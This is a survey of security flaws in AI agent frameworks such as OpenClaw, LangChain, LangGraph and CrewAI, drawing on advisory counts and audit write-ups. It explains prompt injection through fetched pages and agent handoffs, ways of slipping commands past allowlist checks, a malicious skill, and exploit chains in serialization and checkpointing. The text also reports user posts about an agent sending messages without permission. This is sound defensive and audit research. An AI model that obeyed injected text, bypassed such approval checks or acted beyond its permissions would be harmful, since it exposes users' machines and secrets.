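# Finding Security Vulnerabilities in AI Agent Frameworks at Scale

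## How agent frameworks work and what a security audit looks for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what actions to take. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to build its input, read its output and carry out the actions the output specifies, such as opening a file or sending an email. Agent frameworks, such as LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, are libraries that give developers this software ready-made. They organize the work differently (LangGraph has graphs of steps that pass a state along, while CrewAI has "crews" of agents with tasks), but they have much the same parts. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists these as agents, prompts, models, capabilities such as tools, memory, and control policies that can block or redirect an action.

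An agent program is an application that a developer writes with such a framework, such as a customer-support bot. The agent runtime is the code that builds prompts, reads model output, starts tools, stores memory and checks permissions. Some runtimes are part of a framework, and others are part of a finished product. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as easy to overlook. A developer using a framework decides what the resulting program may access, whereas a local agent comes with its planning loop, tools and connections to the machine already built in, and runs with the full privileges of whoever launches it.

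Researchers use the word "framework" loosely. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) calls OpenClaw a framework, but Wang and colleagues exclude it from their study because it isn't a program written with a framework. It helps to check which kind of code a study examined, since a flaw in a library can affect every program that relies on it, while a flaw in one agent program affects only that program's users.

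### One request from start to finish

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. It took its present name in January 2026 and, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, passed 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks. Many studies in this field use it because its code and a long record of its flaws are public.

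Suppose a user sends a Telegram message asking OpenClaw to add up the invoices in a folder and save the total. A Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway, the central process that routes traffic between the other parts. The prompt builder then assembles the model's input. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation page, this includes a base prompt, a prompt for skills (add-on packages of instructions, which third parties can write), some start-up files and any settings for the run. Earlier conversation is also included. The input now combines text from several authors who deserve very different amounts of trust. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model may treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

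The model usually runs on an outside provider's servers. It returns either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, and a parser reads the reply. OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool expects and their types. If the model prints a tool call as text, the runtime can prompt it to reissue the call through the proper interface. These checks catch malformed calls but do much less to stop dangerous ones, because a schema that requires a string will accept the path of either an invoice or a password file.

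Next, the tool dispatcher routes the call. In the design Suwansathit and colleagues describe, file reads and web fetches run inside the agent's own process, while commands for the host machine go back through the gateway to a separate process with shell access. The permission check on this second route compares the command's text with an allowlist and checks whether anyone has approved the command before executing it. Plug-ins can add their own check that runs before a tool call and can block it.

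Then the tool runs, and its output goes back into the conversation for another call to the model. OpenAI's documentation describes the same cycle for the Agents SDK, which runs any tool calls, adds their results to the input, and calls the model again until it gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on turns. The runtime also writes the exchange into the session's stored history, which is one form of memory. The invoices came from outside, and any text in them is now part of the model's next input. Because the history is stored, that text may also be part of later inputs.

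### Why ordinary errors become serious

Zhang and colleagues argue for auditing this chain because an agent can be unsafe even when each of its components is correct. For example, a sandbox that confines the shell doesn't help if the dispatcher picks a tool from outside the sandbox. Even a harmless skill doesn't make the agent safe if the loader runs the skill's set-up code before the permission check. Most safety arguments cover the model, the skills or the sandbox, but not the code that connects them.

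That code has the same kinds of faults that programmers made long before agents existed. A parser might evaluate one of the model's arguments as program code, a skill loader might rebuild stored objects from a downloaded file without checking the file, or a permission check might come after the action it should have prevented. These faults can do more damage in a local agent because every stage of its runtime has the same privileges as the whole agent, so nothing inside the agent contains a fault in any one stage. Unless the user has set up a sandbox, OpenClaw runs commands directly on the host's shell with full access to files and processes. In its default single-user setup, it also runs them without an approval prompt, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as intentional. A path-handling bug that might expose a folder of photos on a photo-resizing website could expose the user's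 stored passwords in OpenClaw, because the OpenClaw process can already read them.

Agents can fail even when the code has no bugs. The trust model describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." A code audit won't catch those, but it can find places where the runtime fails to enforce an intended restriction.

### Trust boundaries and nested execution

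A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Zhang and colleagues diagrammed OpenClaw's data flows and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent connects to the network. At each boundary, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation follows once the data crosses, and which component stands in between and therefore contains the code an auditor would inspect.

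Nested execution, in which one component starts another, adds boundaries. Wang and colleagues give a short example, about 25 lines of code in the style of the Agents SDK. One agent, ResearchAgent, can search the web and hand work to a second, OpsAgent. OpsAgent can send email through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The two agents share a session, an object that keeps the conversation in a small database, and the email tool is set to require approval every time. The user asks for a search for recent updates and an email to notify someone.

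A reviewer who followed only the function calls would learn very little about this program. It calls constructors to create the session, the email tool and the agents, and calls `Runner.run` once near the end. No line calls the search function or has ResearchAgent call OpsAgent. The framework creates those links by interpreting lists and settings.

| Link | What appears in the code | What makes it work |
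|---|---|---|
| Program to runner | A call to `Runner.run` | Ordinary Python call |
| Search tool to any library it uses | Calls inside the tool's body | Ordinary Python calls |
| Each agent to its tool | An entry in the agent's `tools` list | The framework offers the tool to the model and runs it on request |
| ResearchAgent to OpsAgent | An entry in the `handoffs` list | The framework switches agents when the model chooses to |
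| One agent's history to the other | A `session` argument to the run | The framework stores and reloads the conversation |
| Approval to the email tool | `require_approval` with the value "always" | The framework pauses before the tool runs |

The handoff row matters most for security. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool whose name begins with "transfer_to" by default. If the model calls that tool, the second agent takes over and receives the entire conversation so far, unless the developer has set a filter. A web page that ResearchAgent fetched can therefore reach OpsAgent, which has the email tool. Someone who reviewed only ResearchAgent could miss this risk, because that agent has no means of sending anything itself.

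Approval is the program's only guard, and it covers only sending email. Nothing checks the search results or the history passed along in the handoff. The "always" setting doesn't guarantee that a person reviews each email, because OpenAI also lets developers attach a function that approves or rejects these requests automatically. An auditor has to check whether the program has such a function.

In a handoff the second agent replaces the first, but the SDK also allows one agent to run another as a tool and take back the result. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, approvals can then arise at two layers, once for starting the inner agent and again for the tools it uses. Approving the start doesn't settle the inner agent's later requests. An audit of the source code has to describe what the model is able to do, because the code determines only that, and not whether the model will search,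 hand off or send in a given run.

### The auditor's vocabulary

Auditors break such a path into a source, where untrusted data enters; a sink, the sensitive operation the data may reach; and a guard, the check that should stand between them. In the two-agent program, the search results are a source, the email tool is a sink and the approval is a guard. Whether a guard is adequate depends on the sink. The runtime should check that an argument is safe to execute before running a shell command, and that an address is safe to contact before making a web request. Taint analysis tracks whether data from a source can reach a sink without an adequate guard.

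When maintainers accept a report of a flaw, they usually publish an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability. Many advisories carry a CVE number, which identifies that one flaw, and a CWE class, which gives its type. For instance, CWE-22 is path traversal, where a file path escapes the folder it should stay in, and CWE-78 is command injection. GitHub advisories also carry a severity rating on a ten-point scale, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The CWE list was not designed around agents, and *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) adds a second, AI-specific classification to explain how conventional weaknesses show up in OpenClaw.

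Advisories record vulnerabilities that people have already found. To find new ones, researchers mostly read the code themselves or use one of a few automated approaches. Static analysis examines source code without running it. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for misbehaviour. Model checking explores every reachable state of a finite model of the system to see whether a stated property, such as "no email leaves without approval", can fail.

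Recall and precision measure how well a method finds vulnerabilities. Suppose a codebase has 20 known vulnerabilities, and a scanner produces 50 reports, of which 12 are correct and point to 12 different known flaws. Its recall, the share of known vulnerabilities it finds, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Someone has to read through 38 false alarms to find those 12 flaws. A cruder scanner that flagged every line touching a file or a shell might push recall close to 100%, but it would produce too many reports for anyone to finish reading.

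Recall and precision are both less reliable than they look. Recall counts only known flaws, so it leaves out any that nobody has discovered yet. Precision depends on what a study accepts as correct. Wang and colleagues checked 100 reports from their analysis tool by hand and rejected 27. In 25 of those, data could flow from the prompt to the agent's tool, but they rejected the report because that tool was less dangerous than the analysis had assumed, such as a read-only database query.

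### Three claims that studies blur

Those 25 reports identified the path correctly but were wrong about the danger. An auditor who reports a finding may be claiming that a sensitive operation exists in the code, that untrusted data can reach it, or that an attacker can exploit it. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, but people use the word "risk" for all three.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three agent tools that contain the same command-execution operation. In the first, the agent's input flows into the command. In the second, the code overwrites that input with a constant before the command runs, so the input has no effect. The third passes the input through an allowlist, which may or may not be sufficient. A search for the operation alone would flag all three.

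Cui's counts differ widely from one claim to the next. A scan of 67 agent repositories found 23,866 sensitive operations. For 9,821 of them, about 41%, the analysis found evidence that data from an agent-facing or outside source might influence the operation. That figure depends partly on the analyser, which traces data only locally, and less thoroughly in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Python, so failing to find a path doesn't prove that none exists. For the third claim, Cui worked separately on a much smaller set and reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The evidence didn't support calling the other 20 vulnerabilities, given the protections or limits on use that Cui observed. The 22 are not a random sample of the 23,866 operations, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate, but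 they are a good reason not to treat a count of data paths as a count of vulnerabilities.

The third claim also depends on an assumption outside the code about who the attacker is. OpenClaw's trust model supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The project therefore closes reports of prompt injection unless the injection also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. By default, an agent can read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, and the project doesn't treat this as a flaw either. A researcher who assumed that strangers share a gateway would call this a serious leak, even if they agreed with the maintainers about what the code does.

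## What published advisories show about the flaws

Zhang and colleagues counted 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. They kept the 446 that concern source code and turned them into OpenClawBench, a benchmark for scanners. Advisories continued after mid-May. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists one for a flaw in WhatsApp permissions, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.6.6.

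Other totals are far lower. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, reports more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs in public trackers within five months of OpenClaw's breakthrough. It also mentions larger tallies from security vendors, who group the records differently. These totals can all be correct, so a count of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities means little without its source. The contents of the advisories are more useful, and several research teams have sorted them by location, type of error and whether the model played any part.

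### Where OpenClaw's flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, classified the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw up to 15 April 2026. The first version of their paper covered only 190. They place each flaw on two axes. The first is the part of the system where the vulnerable operation happens, divided into ten layers. The second is the stage of an attack at which the flaw would be useful.

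| Layer | What it covers | February (190) | April (470) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connection | Logins, roles and routing between parts | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | Messages arriving from chat apps | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Checks on shell commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's decision to a running tool | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox | 17 | 39 |
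| Plug-in and skill distribution | Third-party add-ons | 7 | 28 |
| Agent context window | Everything the model reads in a session | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | The user's shell, files and network | 0 | 3 |
| Model provider | The connection to the outside model | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 0 | 1 |

The gateway and the chat channels account for 240 of the 470 advisories, just over half. The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Command policy was the largest layer in February, with 24% of the advisories. By April its share had dropped to 16%, although its count had risen by 31.

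The second axis has six stages, which are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Suwansathit and colleagues added context manipulation, in which an attacker changes what the model reads so that it asks for a harmful action, without breaking any code. They marked the stages at which an attacker could use each layer. They marked communication between agents at all six stages based on a single advisory, so that row is a forecast with little support from the advisories. They also report no measure of how often two people would assign an advisory to the same layer.

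The channel flaws show how one mistake can repeat. In the February set, 13 of the 35 arose because the code for a chat app compared a sender's display name or username with the list of permitted people. Users can change those names, so the fixes for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk check only the permanent identifier that the apps give every account. The Telegram code had included an automated test confirming that a permitted username would get through, and the developers reversed it when they fixed the flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues blame OpenClaw's design, in which each of the 15 chat adapters had its own rules for whom to trust.

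### How modest flaws combine

Suwansathit and colleagues draw three main conclusions from OpenClaw's patches and one incident report: modest flaws in different layers can combine into a severe one, the command checks relied too much on the text of a command, and a malicious skill could bypass those checks entirely.

Their example of a combination is a route from a model's tool call to arbitrary commands on the user's machine. OpenClaw has since closed it. The route depended on three assumptions in three places. The gateway's client code accepted a connection address without asking who had supplied it. The code for the agent's tools assumed that any such address would lead somewhere safe. The command handler assumed that anyone allowed to run commands should also be allowed to change the rules about which commands need approval. Each assumption is reasonable if every caller is trustworthy,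 and the advisories carried individual ratings of moderate or high. Together they gave away control of the host. (The paper counts three advisories here, though its reference list has two, which cover three code changes.)

No single check covered the whole path, so Suwansathit and colleagues argue that repairing one layer at a time won't prevent the next chain. They recommend one checkpoint with access to the identity of whoever started a request, the action requested and its parameters. We can't infer from one worked example how many of the other advisories would combine in this way, but research teams have found more chains by reading code by hand.

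The malicious skill is a different kind of failure. It posed as a finance tool on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and its instructions told users to install a "required" program that was malware. OpenClaw gave those instructions the same authority as the operator's own and had no signature to check them against. Users who followed them ran the program themselves, so the command policy didn't apply and better command checks wouldn't have helped.

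### A command checked in one form and run in another

OpenClaw's checker interprets a shell command first, to determine whether to allow it. A shell then interprets the command, and the program that the shell starts interprets its own part. Each interpreter has its own rules for what the text means, so the check is sound only if the checker's interpretation agrees with all the later ones. This is nested interpretation, and nested execution almost always involves it.

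One patched flaw involved command-line options. OpenClaw treats some text utilities, such as `sort`, as safe but forbids certain options. Its checker blocked an option only if it exactly matched a name on a list, but many of these utilities also accept shortened option names that are unambiguous. A shortened forbidden option could therefore pass the check and still work. The fixed checker first expands each option to its full name, then rejects any that are unrecognised or ambiguous.

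OpenClaw's developers fixed this flaw and two related ones as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February 2026. In the first related flaw, the shell joined pieces of text that the checker had read differently. In the second, the checker didn't recognise that a single program contained many tools, so approving the program for one purpose approved it for others. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three flaws to the assumption that OpenClaw could tell what a command would do from its text alone.

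The advisory database of GitLab, a code-hosting company, lists similar flaws. In one, a request carried two versions of the command, and OpenClaw could check one and run the other. In another, the checker examined a command's arguments before the shell had expanded them into file names. In a third, the checker didn't account for the Windows command shell's rules.

One remedy that Suwansathit and colleagues suggest is to start approved programs directly, so that no shell interprets the text first. This wouldn't have fixed the flaw with shortened options, because the program itself interpreted those differently from the check. An auditor has to compare what the check examines with what the sink receives after every intermediate step has interpreted the text.

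### Which weaknesses recur in other projects

OpenClaw is only one project, and an unusual one. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of projects. They searched the GitHub Advisory Database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "llm", "langchain" or "mcp", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. They then read each package's documentation and found that 33 of the packages, with 35 advisories between them, were general-purpose code that had little to do with language models.

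Code injection was the most common label among the 295 advisories, with 24. General command injection and unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data, had 22 each. A separate label for injection into operating-system commands had 19, as did cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in someone's browser), and path traversal had 18. These totals include the unrelated packages, but that doesn't seem to matter much, because injection was also the most common flaw in a random sample of 100 of the other 260 advisories. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding error specific to language models.

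Shen, Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern using different sources in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a study presented at the 2025 Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE). They took the 50 agent projects with the most GitHub stars from a list of 123. They call these "apps", but the set includes frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. They gathered 221 vulnerabilities from the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and ordinary GitHub issues, since developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They then re-sorted the flaws into 14 types because some of the CWE labels overlapped and others were missing or wrong. The most common types were code injection (48), path traversal (39) and faulty login or permission checks (35).

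Permission problems are more prominent in OpenClaw. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 180 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and 162 Reddit posts by its users. Of the 521 weaknesses identified, 35% concerned access, 18% exposed data and 17% injection. The difference probably arises because OpenClaw takes messages from many people and devices and has to determine whose instructions to follow, while a library can leave much of that to the developer who uses it.

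### Flaws that need the model

Most of these errors could occur in software without a language model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate the ones that couldn't. It defines a flaw as "LLM-in-the-loop" if the model's action triggers it. For example, the model may write code that the software runs, choose a tool and its arguments, or produce text that the software displays unsafely. A flaw in loading a model file doesn't count, because an attacker can exploit it before the model produces anything.

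The LiLCVE dataset was drawn from 2,888 distinct vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding bugs in AI software. Five researchers labelled each record independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They left a flaw out of the in-the-loop group whenever the evidence was insufficient. The dataset contains the 116 records that remained, and the model was necessary in 41 of them. In 20 of those 41, software ran code or expressions written by the model. Another 7 involved database queries written by the model, 7 involved tool actions, 4 involved unsafe display of output and 3 involved faulty parsing of output.

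Shen and colleagues had used a looser test, calling a flaw agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves the prompt, the model or the component that retrieves outside documents. By that test, 82 of their 221 flaws (37%) are agent-specific. Of these, 52 are in tools that accept the model's output as arguments without proper checks. Another 12 are in retrieval components, but at least one of those doesn't depend on a model. A LangChain loader followed any address it found in a website's site map, including addresses on an internal network, whether or not a model ever read the pages.

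So the share of flaws that involve the model depends heavily on the definition and on what else is in the dataset.

| Dataset | What counts as involving the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 221 flaws | Exploitation needs the prompt, the model or retrieval | 82 (37%) |
| Ma and colleagues, 116 selected flaws | The model's action triggers the flaw | 41 (35%) |
| Ma and colleagues, all 2,888 records | The same | 41 (1.4%) |
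| Shifat and colleagues, 100 hand-coded advisories | The advisory involves prompt injection | 18 (18%) |
| Suwansathit and colleagues, 470 advisories | The flaw lies in the agent's context window | 11 (2.3%) |

The last row probably understates the model's involvement, because a model's output can also reach flaws in the tool and command layers. The 1.4% is too broad to be a good guide to agents, because Huntr's list includes general machine-learning software that has no agent in it. The 35% and 37% don't confirm each other, because they come from different tests applied to differently chosen flaws.

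### What fixes cost developers

Shen and colleagues also tracked how developers responded to each report. Developers put some mitigation in place within 60 days for 133 of the 221 vulnerabilities and took longer for another 26. The median time to mitigation was 11 days and the longest was 209. For the remaining 62 vulnerabilities, developers had ignored or disputed the report in 52 cases and replied without changing anything in 10.

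Of the 159 vulnerabilities that developers tried to mitigate, 43 remained exploitable. In 24 of the 43, the developers had added a filter that attackers could get around. In 17, they had only posted a warning or moved the code into a package labelled experimental. Another 12 of the 159 were mitigated only if users configured the software properly.

LangChain's PALChain shows why filters for dangerous code fail. This component had a model write Python code to solve arithmetic and logic problems, and then ran the code. After a researcher reported that the code could do anything Python can do, the developers blocked a list of dangerous functions. Researchers found a way around the list, the developers extended it, and researchers bypassed it again. A LangChain developer wrote that approaches based on excluding bad code were "impossible to guarantee". Allowing only a short list of safe operations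 would have been more secure, but it would have removed much of what people used the component for. LangChain moved PALChain to an experimental package.

The main drawback of securing these frameworks is lost functionality, and developers disagree about who should bear it. MetaGPT has to run the software it writes to test it, and some legitimate programs delete files. One of its developers responded to a report by saying there is "always a tradeoff between security and functionality." A Langflow developer thought even a sandbox wouldn't be enough and left the problem to administrators. Containers, which isolate the code from the host, are a common compromise. But Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't easily start a new container for every session, and that a container doesn't help when the agent's job is to change a real database. They didn't measure how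 much time or money developers spent on security.

Ma and colleagues give a rough measure of the effort needed to fix these flaws. The correct fix changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that needed the model and 14 for the others in their dataset. They also tested five AI repair tools, paired with four language models, on both groups. On average, the tools repaired 26% of the flaws that needed the model, about 11 percentage points below their rate for the others. Most of the models were recent at the time, but they included the much older GPT-4o, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the repair rates themselves.

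One failed repair resembles OpenClaw's command checks. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, let a model write database queries, including a kind that could create files on the machine. An AI repair tool blocked all queries containing suspicious words, including harmless ones. The human developers had instead used the database's permission system to refuse the dangerous action. That check runs after the database has interpreted the query, so it doesn't depend on guessing what the text will do.

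### Are these flaws new?

Zhang and colleagues call the errors in agent runtimes "ordinary software faults", made worse by the access these programs have. Shifat and colleagues also see continuity with conventional software, but Suwansathit and colleagues describe the security problems of agent frameworks as structurally different. Akhond and colleagues write that OpenClaw's weaknesses are "not merely ordinary software bugs appearing in a new application".

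If "new" means a new kind of coding error, the evidence favours the first view. Akhond and colleagues themselves fitted all 521 of the weaknesses they found into 59 existing CWE types. Even among the 41 flaws in LiLCVE that need a language model, four familiar injection types make up 66%. The two largest groups in OpenClaw's advisories concern the gateway and the chat channels. Typical mistakes there include trusting a username that can be changed and accepting a message without verifying its source, neither of which requires a language model.

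But CWE labels are weak evidence for the familiar view, because they describe errors in code, and a flaw gets a conventional label whether or not an attacker reaches it through a model. To address this limitation, Shifat and colleagues coded their sample of 100 advisories again, using a list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Two people coded each advisory, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). Supply-chain risk appeared in 44 advisories, excessive agency (giving the model too much power to act) in 20 and prompt injection in 18. In seven, prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency occurred together, and a CWE label such as "command injection" would describe only the last step of such an attack.

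The flaws that seem most clearly new are those where the model itself has to distinguish data from instructions. OpenClaw lets one agent send a message to another. Model providers' interfaces require turns to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had written them, and the receiving model couldn't distinguish them from the user's own. The fix records where each message came from and keeps messages from other agents out of the memory that OpenClaw builds from a session. It also adds a short note before those messages when OpenClaw passes them to the model. The original error could be described as a missing check on origin, which is a familiar flaw, but the note is a less familiar kind of guard because it only works if it changes how the model handles the message.

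Severity is weaker evidence of novelty than it first appears. Ma and colleagues found that 51% of the flaws that need the model were critical, a much larger share than in their comparison groups. The gaps are 15.5 and 30.3 percentage points in the abstract but 28.8 and 35.1 in the body of the paper, and both pairs are uncertain because there were only 41 such flaws. The gap may also come from the mix of flaws, since nearly half of the 41 involve running code that a model wrote, and running untrusted code is dangerous whoever wrote it. In Shen and colleagues' data, code injection had the highest average severity of any type, at 9.24 out of 10.

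The difficulty of repair is better evidence, since Ma and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower for flaws that needed the model, and the gap was similar when they adjusted separately for the repair tool, programming language, severity or year. When they combined the adjustments, the gap shrank to as little as 22%, and they don't report how uncertain that estimate is. The result also concerns AI repair tools, and human developers may find different flaws hard to repair.

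Chains across layers also occur in software without agents. Showing that agents are structurally worse would require comparing OpenClaw with a conventional system of similar size and access, which Suwansathit and colleagues do not do.

Most disclosed flaws therefore look like familiar errors in a program with unusual access to its user's machine. A smaller group can be exploited only through the model, and those flaws appear harder to fix without losing something users want. An auditor also has to treat the model's output as an untrusted source, even though it comes from inside the program.

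### What a count of advisories leaves out

A layer with few advisories may be safe, or nobody may have examined it closely. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low numbers for the model provider (two advisories) and for communication between agents (one) to how new these areas are, and they warn against treating them as a sign of safety. That may be right, but there are too few advisories to tell.

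The dates of OpenClaw's advisories show the effect of search effort. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 in 17 days, or about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, more than twelve a day, and from March to mid-April the rate fell to about five. More people were searching in late February, as the project was becoming famous. The code is unlikely to have become three times worse in those days and then improved. By 26 August 2026 the project had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). A framework with ten advisories may have better code than OpenClaw, or fewer people may have searched it.

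Maintainers' rules for accepting reports also affect the totals. OpenClaw accepts only a narrow range of prompt injection reports, which must account for some of the low count in the context-window layer. LlamaIndex's developers told one reporter that flaws in its feature for turning text into database queries generally don't qualify for a CVE. A project that accepted such reports would have more published flaws for the same code.

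Some problems never become advisories. In the Reddit posts that Akhond and colleagues collected, one user described an agent that got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another said OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Akhond and colleagues didn't verify that the problems in these posts were exploitable.

None of these datasets can give a true rate of vulnerability, because none of the studies recorded a denominator, such as the amount of code examined or the hours spent examining it. To compare two frameworks fairly, the same reviewers would have to spend the same time on each.

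## What expert review by hand finds and where it runs out

An advisory describes a flaw and its fix but usually leaves out how someone found it and why others had missed it. Some reviewers have published accounts that explain both. Like a medical case report, each account can show in detail how a flaw arose and went unnoticed. But even a large number of them can't show how common such flaws are, because reviewers pick targets where they expect to find flaws and mostly write up the searches that succeed.

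### A missing step in LangChain

Programs built with LangChain constantly turn messages, tool calls and other objects into text (serialization) that they can log, cache or send elsewhere, and later rebuild the objects from that text (deserialization). LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key, `lc`. If a dictionary (a set of named values) has that key, the loading code builds a LangChain object from it. It leaves any other dictionary as plain data.

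This is safe only if outsiders can't supply the `lc` key, but the saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, didn't prevent that. They wrote out any outside dictionary containing `lc` unchanged, and the loading code later treated it as a genuine LangChain object. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, points out that the dictionary could come from the model. Prompt injection can influence the free-form data fields that accompany a model's reply, and ordinary features such as event streaming save and reload those fields. The code therefore failed to keep data separate from program structure, which could let an attacker obtain passwords and secret keys from the program's environment variables.

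The loading code and the saving code each looked reasonable by itself. The loading code built only classes on an allowlist, most of which do nothing harmful when built. It could also fill in secrets from environment variables, a convenience that is harmless as long as LangChain wrote the text being loaded. The saving code contained no dangerous operations.

The researcher had noticed that others had studied LangChain's tools and integrations extensively but had published very little about its core library. The researcher worked backwards from dangerous operations to the data that might reach them. Deserialization was an obvious place to start, and the researcher worked out what an attacker could do by controlling the loaded text well before finding a way to control it. The audit was concentrating on the loading code, but the flaw was a missing step in the saving code. The researcher wrote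 that "it's much easier to spot something wrong than to notice something missing," and this step had been missing for two and a half years.

LangChain received the report on 4 December 2025, acknowledged it the next day, and published the advisory for CVE-2025-68664 on 24 December. The fix wraps any outside dictionary that contains the reserved key, so the loader doesn't treat it as an object. LangChain also stopped reading secrets from environment variables by default. The advisory lists 12 affected flows. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw.

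The official CVE record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability. These ratings fit a leak of secrets better than a takeover of the machine. Cyata found no way to run arbitrary code by loading the text alone, only a possible route that requires a further step by the program.

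LangChain paid $4,000 for the report. According to Huntr, which ran the bounty programme, the project's earlier rewards were at most $125. Few specialists would spend weeks on a core library for that, which may partly explain why the omission lasted so long.

### Check Point's audit of six frameworks

Check Point, a larger security company, later bought Cyata. Its researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented their work on agent frameworks at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. Straiker, a security vendor, lists the talk as "No tools required". The title refers to their question of whether an attacker could do harm through the framework itself, whatever tools the developer had added. Earlier attacks on agents had mostly misused a particular tool.

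*The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) counts 11 disclosed vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). In the Claroty podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal spoke of 21 findings and 12 CVEs. Tal's audited projects included Cloudflare's Code Mode, which isn't among the six, and some of the findings never received a CVE, so it would be misleading to add these totals together or treat either as a rate. In both accounts, the flaws were mostly of old kinds, such as unsafe deserialization and path traversal. Tal said that most were simple to fix, because the code lacked a check or calculated something wrongly.

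The best-documented case is in LangGraph, which saves an agent's state after every step through a component called a checkpointer, so that a run can resume after an interruption or go back to an earlier point. An application can let its users search this history with a filter. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes two flaws behind that search in the checkpointer that uses SQLite, a small database that runs inside the program.

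The first flaw was in the database query. LangGraph's checkpointer handled the filter's values safely but inserted the names of the filter's fields directly into the query, so anyone who controlled the names could change what the query did. The second flaw was in the code that rebuilt saved state, which could call any Python function named in the saved data. That is dangerous only if an attacker can supply the data, and the first flaw let an attacker do so by making the query return a checkpoint that nobody had saved. Together, the two flaws let an attacker run commands on the server. The data seemed trustworthy because it came from LangGraph's own database, and a reviewer who checked who could write to that database would have found nobody suspicious.

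The attack worked only if the application accepted filters from its users and used the SQLite checkpointer. LangChain's managed service runs on PostgreSQL instead, so it was not vulnerable. LangGraph's 50 million monthly downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many systems were exposed. The attack was an ordinary web application attack and, as *The Runtime Is the Bug* notes, didn't require anyone to trick a model.

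Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025, together with a similar query flaw in the checkpointer for Redis, another database. LangChain fixed the SQLite query in 21 days, after which the flaws could no longer be chained together. The Redis fix took 93 days and the deserialization fix took 106. Porat also found queries that pasted in values labelled as whole numbers. Python doesn't enforce such labels when a program runs, but someone reading the code could easily mistake them for a check.

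CrewAI's flaw was in a third-party library that it used to extract text from PDFs. Tal told Claroty that CrewAI's developers probably didn't realize how much else the library function did, including processing the document's images, fonts and compressed data. The call looks harmless in CrewAI's own code, but inside the library, untrusted files reached a complicated and vulnerable parser that had been around since about 2005.

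In Google's ADK, a component meant for development could write files. Check Point reported that Python code written this way could run when the program imported it, with access to the program's credentials. A component that writes code is reasonable on a developer's own laptop. But *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports that this one required no login by default and that one of Google's deployment commands put it online in that state. Google first disputed the finding, then made changes and paid $3,133.70, according to press reports. Callahan calls the fix partial. As of 6 August 2026, the flaw had no CVE number.

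### From a web page to the host

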